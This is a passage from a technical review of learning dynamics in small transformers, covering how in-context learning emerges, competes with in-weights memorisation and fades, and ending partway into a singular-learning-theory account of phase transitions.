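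Early resets succeeded, so the timing of weight decay may matter too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested this on a different problem, where a two-layer transformer had to apply two learned permutations in succession and generalise to pairs it had not been trained on. As in the 2023 work on ICL, only a middle range of decay worked. At the best initial scale, accuracy on new pairs reached 90% with a decay of 0.001, but stayed near chance with no decay or with 0.003 or more.

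Weight decay applied for only a quarter of training could work as well as decay throughout, with 93% accuracy against 91%. Accuracy stayed at chance when the decay covered the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, but starting the same window 400 steps later was enough for full success. Ali interprets this as a critical period that determines whether the network memorises or composes. A simpler explanation may be that the early window damaged the network before it had learned anything. The windowed runs used a decay of 0.004 to match the total regularisation of decay throughout training, and a constant decay that strong prevented generalisation. The effect did not carry over to grokking on modular arithmetic, where a well-chosen constant decay produced generalisation five times faster than decay confined to a window.

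## Do the two solutions compete for limited room in the network?

In-context learning (ICL) can fade without weight decay, so something else must be able to remove a working solution. One possibility is that the network has too few weights, attention heads or residual-stream dimensions to hold both solutions at full strength.

A shortage of room could either cause fading or prevent it. In crowding, each solution would fit in the network alone, but both need some of the same parts. As the later solution grows, it takes over heads or residual-stream directions that the earlier one relies on, and the earlier one stops working. But if the network can't store the training tasks well enough for memorising to ever reach a lower loss than generalising, the generalising solution stays.

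Making a network larger could therefore either slow the fading or cause it. Extra room should relieve crowding and slow the fading. But it also raises the storage limit, so a larger network could memorise a pool of tasks that a smaller one could not, and lose a solution that the smaller one would have kept.

Crowding also doesn't determine which solution fades. Singh and colleagues, who proposed the crowding explanation in 2023, assume that training eventually favors in-weights learning (IWL) for some other reason, such as imperfect matching.

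### Wider networks lose ICL more slowly

The default 2023 network has a 64-dimensional residual stream, which has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another. The network has to represent 1,600 characters and their labels, so it must use directions that partly overlap. The cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ in 64 dimensions and about 0.06 in 256. Whatever one circuit writes to the stream therefore adds some noise to what another circuit reads, and the noise shrinks as the stream gets wider.

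Singh and colleagues did not measure this interference, but they varied the width of the network. Wider networks reached a higher peak of ICL, lost it more slowly, and did better on the IWL test. This fits the crowding explanation, although within the range tested the extra width only delayed the fading.

The 18-layer network in the depth comparison lost ICL about as fast as the 12-layer one, even though it had 144 heads instead of 96 (eight per layer). If the network was short of something, it was probably stream width rather than the number of heads. However, the experiment doesn't completely separate stream width from head width, because heads normally divide the embedding among themselves. At the default width, each head would have only 8 dimensions for comparing images, and widening the stream would widen every head too.

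### What the controls rule out

Singh and colleagues concluded that width preserves ICL in the mixed setting by reducing its competition with IWL. To check whether wider networks are simply better at ICL, they trained networks of different widths on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Each dataset had the same form as the test for its strategy. Extra width consistently helped on the IWL-only data but not on the ICL-only data.

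The finding that width helps IWL strengthens this argument. If the two solutions affected each other only through how fast and how well each one learned, a change that improved recall should have made ICL fade sooner, but in the mixed setting ICL faded later.

Even so, the evidence for crowding is indirect. The controls rule out one rival explanation but not others, and they don't show that the two circuits use the same directions. A wider network might copy more confidently without getting more answers right, and accuracy doesn't measure that confidence. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, stronger copying leaves less error for the memorising part to learn from, which would slow the takeover even if the circuits shared nothing.

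The IWL-only control may also test the wrong competitor, because context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) needs the correct label in the sequence and the control leaves it out. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that CIWL and ICL share sub-circuits, so shared parts can help a solution as well as crowd it out.

Singh and colleagues also cite their selective weight decay result as evidence of competition. But a penalty on the MLP would also protect copying in Nguyen and Reddy's model, where the two parts have separate weights, so this result is weak evidence that room is limited.

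### One attention head with two jobs

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for both solutions in the Markov chain task, which shows more concretely what the two share. They replaced what each connection between network parts carried with an average over many sequences, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed.

The generalising circuit is the induction head. The memorising circuit, which they call a task recognition head, has an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

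1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP encodes the pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The result is a task vector, which identifies the chain that produced the sequence.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

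In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n),$$

where $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $\psi$ the decoder and $\hat{\pi}_n$ the prediction.

The encoder has to be nonlinear so that it can encode each pair of previous and current states jointly. For example, the sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB come from very different chains. If the network encoded the previous and current states separately and averaged the codes, both sequences would give the same result, because each has four As and three Bs as previous states and three As and four Bs as current ones.

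Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the task vector by taking it from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then used the first chain's transition matrix to make its predictions. They also found that the task vector encodes which chain is likely, not the transition frequencies.

In the second attention layer, an induction head has to concentrate on the few positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state, while the memorising circuit has to spread its attention over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues measured narrow attention in this layer during the generalising phase and broad attention during the memorising phase. The layer's single head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so it can't fully support both patterns at once.

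This looks like competition for one attention head, though Gibson and colleagues attribute the fading to the lower loss of memorising. Both could be true. The lower loss could determine which circuit lasts, and the shared head could explain why the other can't remain intact. If competition matters, a network with two heads in that layer should keep more of its induction head, because the circuits would no longer have to share one.

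### A pool too large to memorise

The evidence for a storage limit comes from the same networks. The time between generalising and memorising grows with the number of chains, $K$, roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, where the threshold $K_2^*$ is near 7,000. Gibson and colleagues fitted this formula, plus a linear offset, to medians over four seeds. They infer that above $K_2^*$ the generalising solution never fades.

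No finite run could confirm this directly. Ignoring the offset, the formula gives a wait 3,600 times longer at 6,900 chains than at 1,000, so a very slow takeover near the threshold would look the same as no takeover. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* makes the opposite extrapolation for regression, which could also be right because the tasks differ.

A second estimate gives each chain a memorisation score, which is the network's loss on sequences from that chain minus the loss of the ideal predictor that counts transitions. A negative score means the network predicts better than counting allows. Scores varied by about 0.001 even in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, which they can't memorise, so Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised only if its score was below −0.001.

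The fraction of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and Gibson and colleagues fitted that curve to estimate where it would level off. When the pool held more than about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them. The final fraction kept falling as the pool grew, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. They consider this consistent with the estimate of 7,000.

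A simple store of fixed size would hold a smaller fraction of the chains as the pool grew, but the fraction would never reach zero. With room for 1,000 chains, it would hold half of a pool of 2,000 and a tenth of a pool of 10,000. For the fraction to reach zero, adding chains must make the ones already stored harder to retrieve. That is plausible, since a larger pool crowds more task vectors into the same space. But the decline could also level off beyond the measured range, and then the threshold implied by the straight line wouldn't exist. The scores are good evidence that storage becomes partial, but weaker evidence that it stops altogether.

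### Which part runs out of room

To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the memorising circuit. It receives pairs of neighbouring states directly and averages their encodings, so it can't form an induction head. They then searched for the largest pool on which it could still reach a lower training loss than counting.

| Change to the minimal network | Largest pool it can usefully memorise |
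|---|---|
| Second hidden layer in the encoder | Almost unchanged |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Rises from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| More dimensions in the task vector, up to about 100 | Grows roughly exponentially |

The results suggest that the limit is in the decoder and the width of the task vector. Identifying which chain produced a sequence is comparatively easy, but turning that information into the right probabilities is hard.

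Park and colleagues had already looked for stored transitions in the second MLP, which Gibson and colleagues identify as the decoder. For each of 100 transitions from the training chains, they found the neuron whose output best matched the correct next-state probabilities. They then compared these matches with those for unseen transitions and random vectors. The layer has 256 neurons, and each chain has 10 next-state distributions, one for each current state. If every distribution had its own neuron, the layer could store only 25 chains, so a network that memorises more chains has to combine neurons to make its predictions.

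Widening this network could strengthen the generalising solution as well as the memorising one. When the task vector has about 100 dimensions, enough for all 10 × 10 transition frequencies, and the pool is very large, the minimal circuit learns to read those frequencies from the task vector and generalises without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues saw the same in the full transformer after forcing its second attention layer to attend evenly. Once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, all the usual phases appeared, including generalisation.

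### When the circuits are nearly independent

Turnbull and Simon's 2026 paper lists Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) among explanations based on competing circuits. This is the conference version of Nguyen and Reddy's paper, and it gives the second author's full name, Gautam Reddy Nallamala. The circuits in that paper do compete, but only to reduce the remaining training error, and are otherwise largely independent.

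The task makes this independence easy to achieve. Each token has a 63-dimensional item and a separate label slot, and the target's label slot is empty. Attention can write the copied label there without disturbing the item that the MLP uses for recall. Copying also takes very little space because there are only two possible labels.

Memorising the labels also takes little storage, because each item has one of two labels, which is one bit. A three-layer MLP of their size has roughly 300,000 weights, so even their largest pool of 50,000 items leaves about six weights per bit. In the Markov chain task, each 10-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000. Gibson and colleagues' transformer has only about 91,000 weights, going by its published dimensions. This comparison is crude, because the network can beat the counting predictor with approximate matrices, but it makes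 a storage limit far more likely in this task.

This difference helps explain why Nguyen and Reddy's test favoured speed over capacity, while Gibson and colleagues needed both, with speed setting the lower threshold $K_1^*$ and storage probably setting the upper one. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the same distinction reconciles earlier disagreements about whether generalisation depends on timing or capacity. They also cite work on diffusion models that found a similar model-dependent threshold, beyond which overfitting disappears even in long training.

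The 2023 networks don't clearly fit either case. Networks of the same kind could learn the labels from IWL-only data, so a storage limit probably didn't determine whether ICL faded. But all 12 layers of the 2023 networks wrote to the same 64-dimensional stream, which had no separate slot for a copied label, so crowding is more plausible there than in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network.

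## Can the later solution help the earlier one to appear?

Two solutions that share weights can interfere with each other, but training one can also prepare those weights for the other. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found both effects in a small transformer and called the combination strategy coopetition, after the game theory term for rivals that cooperate and compete at the same time. They use it to explain why in-context learning (ICL) appears at all in a network that eventually replaces it.

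### Four tests for a hybrid solution

Their network has two attention layers with eight heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers. It trains on the handwritten characters again, but flips and rotations raise the number of classes to 12,800, with 20 drawings each. A training sequence has two image-label pairs and a query image. As in the 2023 experiments, the pairs always include the query's character, and labels stay fixed throughout training.

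Four tests show whether the network is using the input, its stored associations, or both.

| Test | What the sequence contains | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | The query's character and one other, relabelled 0 and 1 | High accuracy means the network reads the pairing from the input |
| IWL | Neither the query's character nor its label | High accuracy means the network recalls labels from its weights alone |
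| CIWL | The correct label, but beside a drawing of some other character | High accuracy means the network uses stored associations, perhaps with help from the labels in the input |
| Flip | Both characters, with their training labels swapped | Accuracy of 1 means ICL controls the answer, and 0 means stored associations do |

Suppose training always gives character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25. A Flip sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24, with X as the query. A network using ICL answers 25, and a network using the labels it learned in training answers 24. On every test except the IWL test, only the two labels in the input count, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

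ICL appeared first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used both ICL and stored associations, and its Flip accuracy fell from its peak towards zero as it relied more on the stored associations. By the end of training it scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. Its accuracy on the IWL test stayed close to chance, and even a run 16 times as long reached only 0.08%, against a chance level of about 0.008%.

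The final network therefore relies on context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), since it can use its stored associations only to choose among the labels in its context. However, Singh and colleagues found a trace of pure memory in the direct path from the input embedding to the output. With every attention head removed, this path alone gave the correct label, out of two, 62% of the time. Removing the path and keeping the heads lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, so the path contributes little.

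### How one circuit turns into the other

In the final network, each second-layer head attends from the query image to the label that was paired with that character in training, wherever the label now appears, and copies it to the output. To test whether this attention causes the answer, Singh and colleagues forced individual heads to divide their attention between the two labels in fixed proportions. The network's answers followed those proportions almost perfectly.

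A one-layer network can learn the same strategy equally well, but the two-layer network relies heavily on its first layer, which shapes what the second-layer heads find at each label's position. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's influence on how those positions match the query, accuracy on the CIWL test fell to 57.5%. Removing the first layer's influence on what the heads copy from those positions lowered accuracy to 59.3%. Removing its influence on the query's side of the match had little effect (95.4%).

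This dependence makes sense if the network converted an existing circuit. During the ICL period, the network has an ordinary induction circuit, in which first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the previous token, the image. Later, these heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think that the heads then turn each label into something like a typical embedding of its character. The second-layer heads can still match and copy, but they match against this stored embedding instead of the image in the input.

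In the Flip example, if the first layer attends to the previous token, it puts information about X beside the label 25, and the answer is 25. If it attends to the label itself, the position with label 24 holds the stand-in for X, and the answer is 24. The matching and copying steps are the same in both cases.

The stand-ins are still a hypothesis, as Singh and colleagues could not read them directly, partly because the network seems to spread 12,800 associations over eight small heads. Sharpening a single head's attention improved its answers when it worked alone but often made the whole network worse, which suggests that the heads depend on one another in ways that average attention patterns don't show.

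The evidence that the second layer stays the same is stronger, because it comes from swapping weights between checkpoints. At every checkpoint, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer and the output weights with those from the end of the run. After an initial flat stretch, the patched networks' test scores rose and fell just as the originals' had. When they combined the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint with the second layer from each later checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from the first of those checkpoints onwards.

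Fading in this network therefore removes only half of the induction circuit. ICL ends because the first layer changes, and the second layer at the end of training still supports ICL if it receives the right input. In the gated model from Bryan Chan's group, the whole copying circuit stays intact, but the model stops using it.

### Borrowing the second layer

If both solutions need the same second layer, learning CIWL could help ICL to form. Singh and colleagues tested this with data that only ICL can solve, in which every sequence pairs characters with labels at random. A network trained on this data from scratch got stuck on a plateau. Their conference slides mark the plateau at a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is the loss of a network that has narrowed the answer to the two labels in the input but guesses between them. ICL had emerged faster on the ordinary data, where labels are fixed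 and stored associations also work.

They then repeated the training on ICL-only data with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run. The rest of the network now learned ICL quickly. In *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, a doctoral thesis that expands on this work, Singh (2025) calls this method clamping. It shows which part of the network was delaying the whole.

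The borrowed weights came from a network that had once used ICL, so they might have kept something from that period. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on sequences like those in the CIWL test, which ICL cannot solve, and borrowed its second layer at different stages. Weights from early checkpoints did not help, since the useful circuit had not yet formed. Weights taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences allowed ICL to form. Later weights did not, probably because the second layer had become too specialised.

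This is good evidence that a network can build the second half of an induction circuit without ever doing ICL. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary run, where ICL was already strong after about 3 million sequences, well before the CIWL-only network had a useful second layer. The two runs use different data, so their sequence counts are not directly comparable, and in the ordinary run both solutions train the second layer at once. But CIWL is unlikely to have been far advanced when ICL appeared, so the help must have come from a partly built circuit.

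The second layer from the end of an ordinary run still supports ICL, while a late one from the CIWL-only run does not. Passing through ICL seems to leave the second layer in a form that ICL can still use. The thesis adds that the CIWL-only network started from the same random weights as the network that borrowed from it. With different starting weights, the two might have encoded the same information along different directions, so these results do not show that any CIWL circuit would work in any network.

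### Why ICL needs a head start

CIWL helps ICL appear only while the network has not fully learned CIWL. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, where ICL would also lower the loss. Networks from early checkpoints learned ICL and later lost it, while networks from late checkpoints kept CIWL and never learned ICL.

Singh and colleagues list three conditions for a solution to appear and then fade. It must reduce the loss, lie close to the path that training takes towards the final solution, and form faster than that solution. The third condition is the race between learning speeds described earlier. Their results on smaller datasets fit this condition. With 1,600 classes instead of 12,800, ICL never controlled the answers on the Flip test, and when each class also had only 5 drawings, ICL did not emerge. They suspect that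 CIWL forms too quickly when there are few classes to store.

They also rejected two other explanations, one of which was that bursty data, which always include an example of the query's character, force a network to learn ICL before CIWL. To test this, they trained a network whose first-layer heads could not attend to the previous token. ICL never formed, and CIWL developed much as usual. Training can therefore reach CIWL without first forming ICL, even though ICL shares half its circuit with CIWL.

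The other possibility was that the random starting weights happened to lie close to an ICL solution. In the main run, three first-layer heads (numbers 1, 4 and 7) supplied the previous-token step, and removing them around the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the ICL test to chance. Singh and colleagues retrained from the same starting weights with those heads disabled throughout. ICL appeared slightly later and faded slightly more slowly. Other heads had supplied the previous-token step instead, so ICL did not depend on a lucky start in those three. The result is less conclusive about luck in general, because any of the five remaining first-layer heads might also have started in a favourable position.

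### When sharing helps and when it hurts

An induction circuit does not always need this help. Muşat and colleagues (2025) trained simplified transformers on a minimal task that only ICL can solve, and the circuit formed unaided. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network also learned to copy when its items came from an unlimited pool, which left it nothing to memorise. Singh and colleagues limit their claim to their own setup, where ICL fails to emerge quickly on its own. They link the plateau to the need for several parts of the circuit to be right at once, which suggests that help matters more when the parts are hard to learn together.

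Nor does every memorising solution help. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer network that predicts the second token of a pair. Common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can store, and rare tokens never repeat. The memorising route here is a direct map from a token to its partner in the output layer, and it shares nothing with the induction circuit. It also forms first. Once it has formed, the average training signal that reaches the induction circuit shrinks to roughly a fraction

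$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

of its former size, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token appears with an unusual partner. If both are 0.1, the signal falls to 19%. The fraction is exact only in the limit where the memorising route is complete and the vocabulary is also very large. A rival that shares no parts therefore only holds ICL back, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

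In the same paper, Musat and colleagues studied a three-layer network with one head per layer, where an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The boundary between starting weights that led to different circuits was gradual when both circuits used layer 1 for the same previous-token step. It was sharp when the two circuits needed the same layer for different jobs. They interpreted the gradual boundary as a sign of cooperation between circuits and the sharp boundaries as a sign of competition.

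In Singh and colleagues' network, in-context learning (ICL) and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) use the second layer for the same job, so training on either improves that layer for both. But they use the first layer for different jobs, so one has to displace the other.

### A loss function for the race

To check that this reasoning produces fading, Singh and colleagues reduced it to four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, that gradient descent adjusts towards target values $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$. The loss is

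$$
\mathcal{L} = \left(\|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \mu_1\right)\,\|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a \otimes d\|^2 .
$$

The tensor product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ is the array with entries $a_i b_j c_k$, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of an array's entries.

- $\|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2$ is the error of ICL. The vector $a$ represents the first-layer part of the circuit, and $b$ and $c$ represent the second-layer parts. A product is right only if all its factors are right together, as in a circuit.
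- $\|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2$ is the error of CIWL. It has its own first-layer part, $d$, but reuses $b$ and $c$.
- The offset $\mu_1$ makes CIWL the better solution in the end. The two errors multiply, so at $\mu_1 = 0$ a perfect version of either solution would bring this part of the loss to zero. With $\mu_1 > 0$, perfect ICL still leaves $\mu_1$ times the error of CIWL.
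- $\alpha\|a \otimes d\|^2$ is the competition. It grows when $a$ and $d$ are both large, which represents the two incompatible uses of the first layer.

The cooperation comes from $b$ and $c$. Gradient descent pulls $a$ towards its target with a strength proportional to $(b \cdot b^*)(c \cdot c^*)$, which is small while $b$ and $c$ still point in random directions. Improving $b$ and $c$ therefore speeds up the learning of $a$, and reducing the error of CIWL also trains them.

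In the reported simulation, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ are 0.1. The ICL error dropped quickly, and after about 5,000 iterations $a$ was nearly correct. Then $d$ caught up, $a$ shrank back to zero, and the ICL error rose again. Most of 12 random starts followed the same pattern, and a few never left the initial plateau.

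A simplified version shows why $a$ shrinks. Hold $b$ and $c$ at their targets and scale all the targets to size 1. Let $p$ be the fraction of $a^*$ that the network has learned and $q$ the fraction of $d^*$. The loss becomes

$$
\mathcal{L}(p, q) = \left((1-p)^2 + \mu_1\right)(1-q)^2 + \alpha\, p^2 q^2 .
$$

| State | Loss with $\mu_1 = 0.1$ | Loss with $\mu_1 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither solution ($p = 0$, $q = 0$) | 1.1 | 1 |
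| ICL only ($p = 1$, $q = 0$) | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only ($p = 0$, $q = 1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Both at full strength ($p = 1$, $q = 1$) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\mu_1 = 0.1$, ICL alone removes about nine tenths of the loss, and CIWL can reduce the rest. If ICL stays at full strength, the best value of $q$ is 0.5, which halves the remaining loss to 0.05. With $q$ at 0.5, lowering $p$ to 0.91 reduces the loss further, and the best $q$ is then 0.57. Each fall in $p$ raises the best $q$, which in turn lowers the best $p$, until $p = 0$ and $q = 1$.

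With $\mu_1 = 0$, ICL alone brings the loss to zero, and nothing pushes $q$ upwards. In the full simulation at this setting, the faster solution formed first and stayed, and $d$ shrank to zero.

The model also reproduced a detail that Singh and colleagues had not built in. Just as ICL neared completion, CIWL's error briefly rose before it continued to fall. They then found the same small bump in the transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They do not fully understand the bump, but they suspect that the growth of ICL sets back a CIWL circuit slowly forming in parallel.

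This agreement is encouraging for such a small model, but it cannot show that the competition term, which is an assumption, is the right description. A real first layer has eight heads, and the model does not explain why some could not keep attending to the previous token while the rest attend to the label. It also does not show how much the shared parts contribute to the rise of ICL. A version with separate copies of $b$ and $c$ for each solution would test this directly.

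### Making ICL last

The case $\mu_1 = 0$ suggests that ICL would last if its final loss were as low as CIWL's. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the input identical to the query, which removed imperfect matching, the likely source of ICL's higher loss. There were still 20 drawings per character, so storing the labels was as hard as before.

In the two-layer network, ICL now emerged and stayed, and accuracy on the Flip test rose to 1. ICL also showed no sign of declining when the experiment was repeated with a 12-layer network with MLPs, in which each input had eight pairs and the three images of the query's character were exact copies of the query. This evidence is less complete, because fading takes much longer in the larger network and ICL had not fully disappeared from the comparison run when that run ended. According to Singh, the larger network also received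 image vectors computed in advance, unlike the 2023 networks.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that the solution with the lower loss remains at the end of training. It provides little evidence about cooperation, because a model in which the two solutions shared nothing would make the same prediction, provided that ICL formed first.

### How far the result extends

ICL emerged in the two-layer network only with learned positional embeddings, in which training finds a separate vector for each position in the sequence. It did not emerge with fixed sinusoidal or rotary embeddings, two common alternatives. Singh and colleagues suspect that these make it harder for the first layer to learn to attend to the previous token. Larger networks do not have this restriction. Different random seeds changed the timing of the fading but not its general course.

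MLP layers complicate the account. With 12,800 classes and 20 drawings per class, two-layer networks behaved much the same with or without MLPs. But with 5 drawings per class, ICL faded and later came back in the networks with MLPs. This makes it hard to tell which solution such networks would end with, so Singh and colleagues confined their main analysis to attention-only networks. With few classes and few drawings, networks with MLPs also learned much more pure in-weights recall. The finding that training ends in CIWL may therefore depend partly on the absence of MLPs.

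Fading does not always require shared circuitry either, as the kernel models of Turnbull and Simon show.

### Attention heads that change jobs in language models

The closest parallel in language models comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads output an encoding of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this encoding to a model's computation can make the model perform the task even on a prompt that doesn't indicate it.

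The two groups of heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both. Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, at least in models with over a billion parameters.

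In training checkpoints of seven Pythia models, which are open language models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strong function-vector heads at the end of training had begun as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

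Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which a head abandons once the better mechanism is available. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, so their induction scores drop as their attention becomes more varied. But disabling function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still does serious damage, which is hard to explain on this view. Yin and Steinhardt suggest preventing induction heads from forming and observing the effect on function-vector heads, but they did not run this experiment.

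In the thesis, Singh suggests that these changing heads could be a large-scale counterpart of the switch from ICL to CIWL, since both involve using the input to pick out something already stored. But the two cases differ in important ways. Accuracy on prompts with examples kept rising in the Pythia models, so the ability did not fade. Also, in Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture, the earlier mechanism helps the later one to form, not the other way round.

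The scores also cannot show where the change took place. An induction score measures where a head attends, which depends on the outputs of earlier layers as well as the head's own weights. A head could therefore lose its induction score because earlier layers changed, as in Singh and colleagues' network. Swapping layers between Pythia checkpoints would help locate the change.

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also varies with a model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that gain layers during training or run some of their layers more than once. The modified models relied more on induction heads, both for prompts with worked examples and for predicting tokens late in a text. If function-vector heads replace induction heads during training, the extent to which they do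 so differs between designs.

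## Does singular learning theory predict when a simple solution gives way?

Some networks keep the ridge solution to the end of training, even though memorising their pool of tasks would lower the loss. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the memorising solution. Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions. The argument needs no details about circuits, because it compares solutions by their loss and complexity, and the amount of data determines the relative weight of the two.

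### The probability of a region of weights

Gradient descent ends at one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian inference gives every setting a probability. Bayesian inference starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, and after $n$ examples the posterior probability of $w$ is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples, where the loss must be a negative log probability, such as cross-entropy.

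A solution occupies a region of weight space, since slightly different weights give nearly the same answers. The posterior probability of a region $U$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

and the region's free energy is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

A region can have low free energy because its best setting has a low loss, or because many other settings are nearly as good. After $n$ examples, a setting whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the region's minimum contributes almost nothing to the integral. If $u$ is the best setting and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of its loss, then roughly

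$$F_n(U) \approx nL_n(u) - \log V(1/n).$$

The second term penalizes complexity. It is large when the volume of good settings shrinks quickly as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

### Why a parameter count is the wrong charge

Classical statistics assumes that the loss around a minimum is shaped like a quadratic bowl. Halving $\varepsilon$ then shrinks the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum by the same factor in every direction, so with $d$ parameters its volume $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The resulting complexity penalty is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, to which every parameter contributes equally.

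This rule fails for neural networks. For example, a network that computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$ and should output $x$ is perfect whenever $ab = 1$, so its minima form a curve. Only moving off this curve raises the loss, so the two parameters count as one.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a measure that allows for this. Near a minimum $w^*$, the volume of good settings behaves like

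$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ a whole number that matters less. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In the classical case it equals $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters.

Their two examples both have two parameters, but the LLC is 1 for the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and 1/4 for $w_1^2w_2^4$. Halving the tolerance halves the volume in the first case and reduces it by only about 16% in the second. The LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights when the tolerance halves. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) develops this link by proving that there is a code that uses a network to describe data and has an excess length that, for large samples, depends on the LLC.

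With this exponent in place of $d/2$, the free energy becomes

$$F_n(U) = nL_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The smaller terms include one that grows like $\log\log n$ and a constant that depends on the prior.

### Where the two solutions change places

Suppose that $u$ is a simple, less accurate solution and $v$ a complex, more accurate one. Write $\Delta L$ for the amount by which the loss of $u$ exceeds that of $v$, and $\Delta\lambda$ for the amount by which the LLC of $v$ exceeds that of $u$. If the smaller terms cancel, the difference in free energy is

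$$F_n(U) - F_n(V) = n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log n .$$

The simple solution is more probable while this is negative. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the complex solution overtakes it when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 50, the ratio is 5,000 and the switch comes near $n = 54{,}500$.

| Examples, $n$ | Advantage of the complex solution in fit, $n\,\Delta L$ | Its extra charge for complexity, $\Delta\lambda\log n$ | More probable solution |
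|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Complex |

Halving the loss gap to 0.005, or doubling the LLC gap instead, moves the switch to about 117,000 examples. The switch is also abrupt. With the original gaps, the odds are almost 9,000 to 1 in favour of the complex solution only a thousand examples after the switch.

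If the more accurate solution is also the simpler one, there is no crossover, and the formula never favours the other.

### A switch that sampling makes and training does not

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with both Bayesian sampling and gradient descent. The paper's network compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and its good solutions are regular polygons. The pentagon represents only five of the inputs, with a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher by 1.5 because the sixth arrow fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free.

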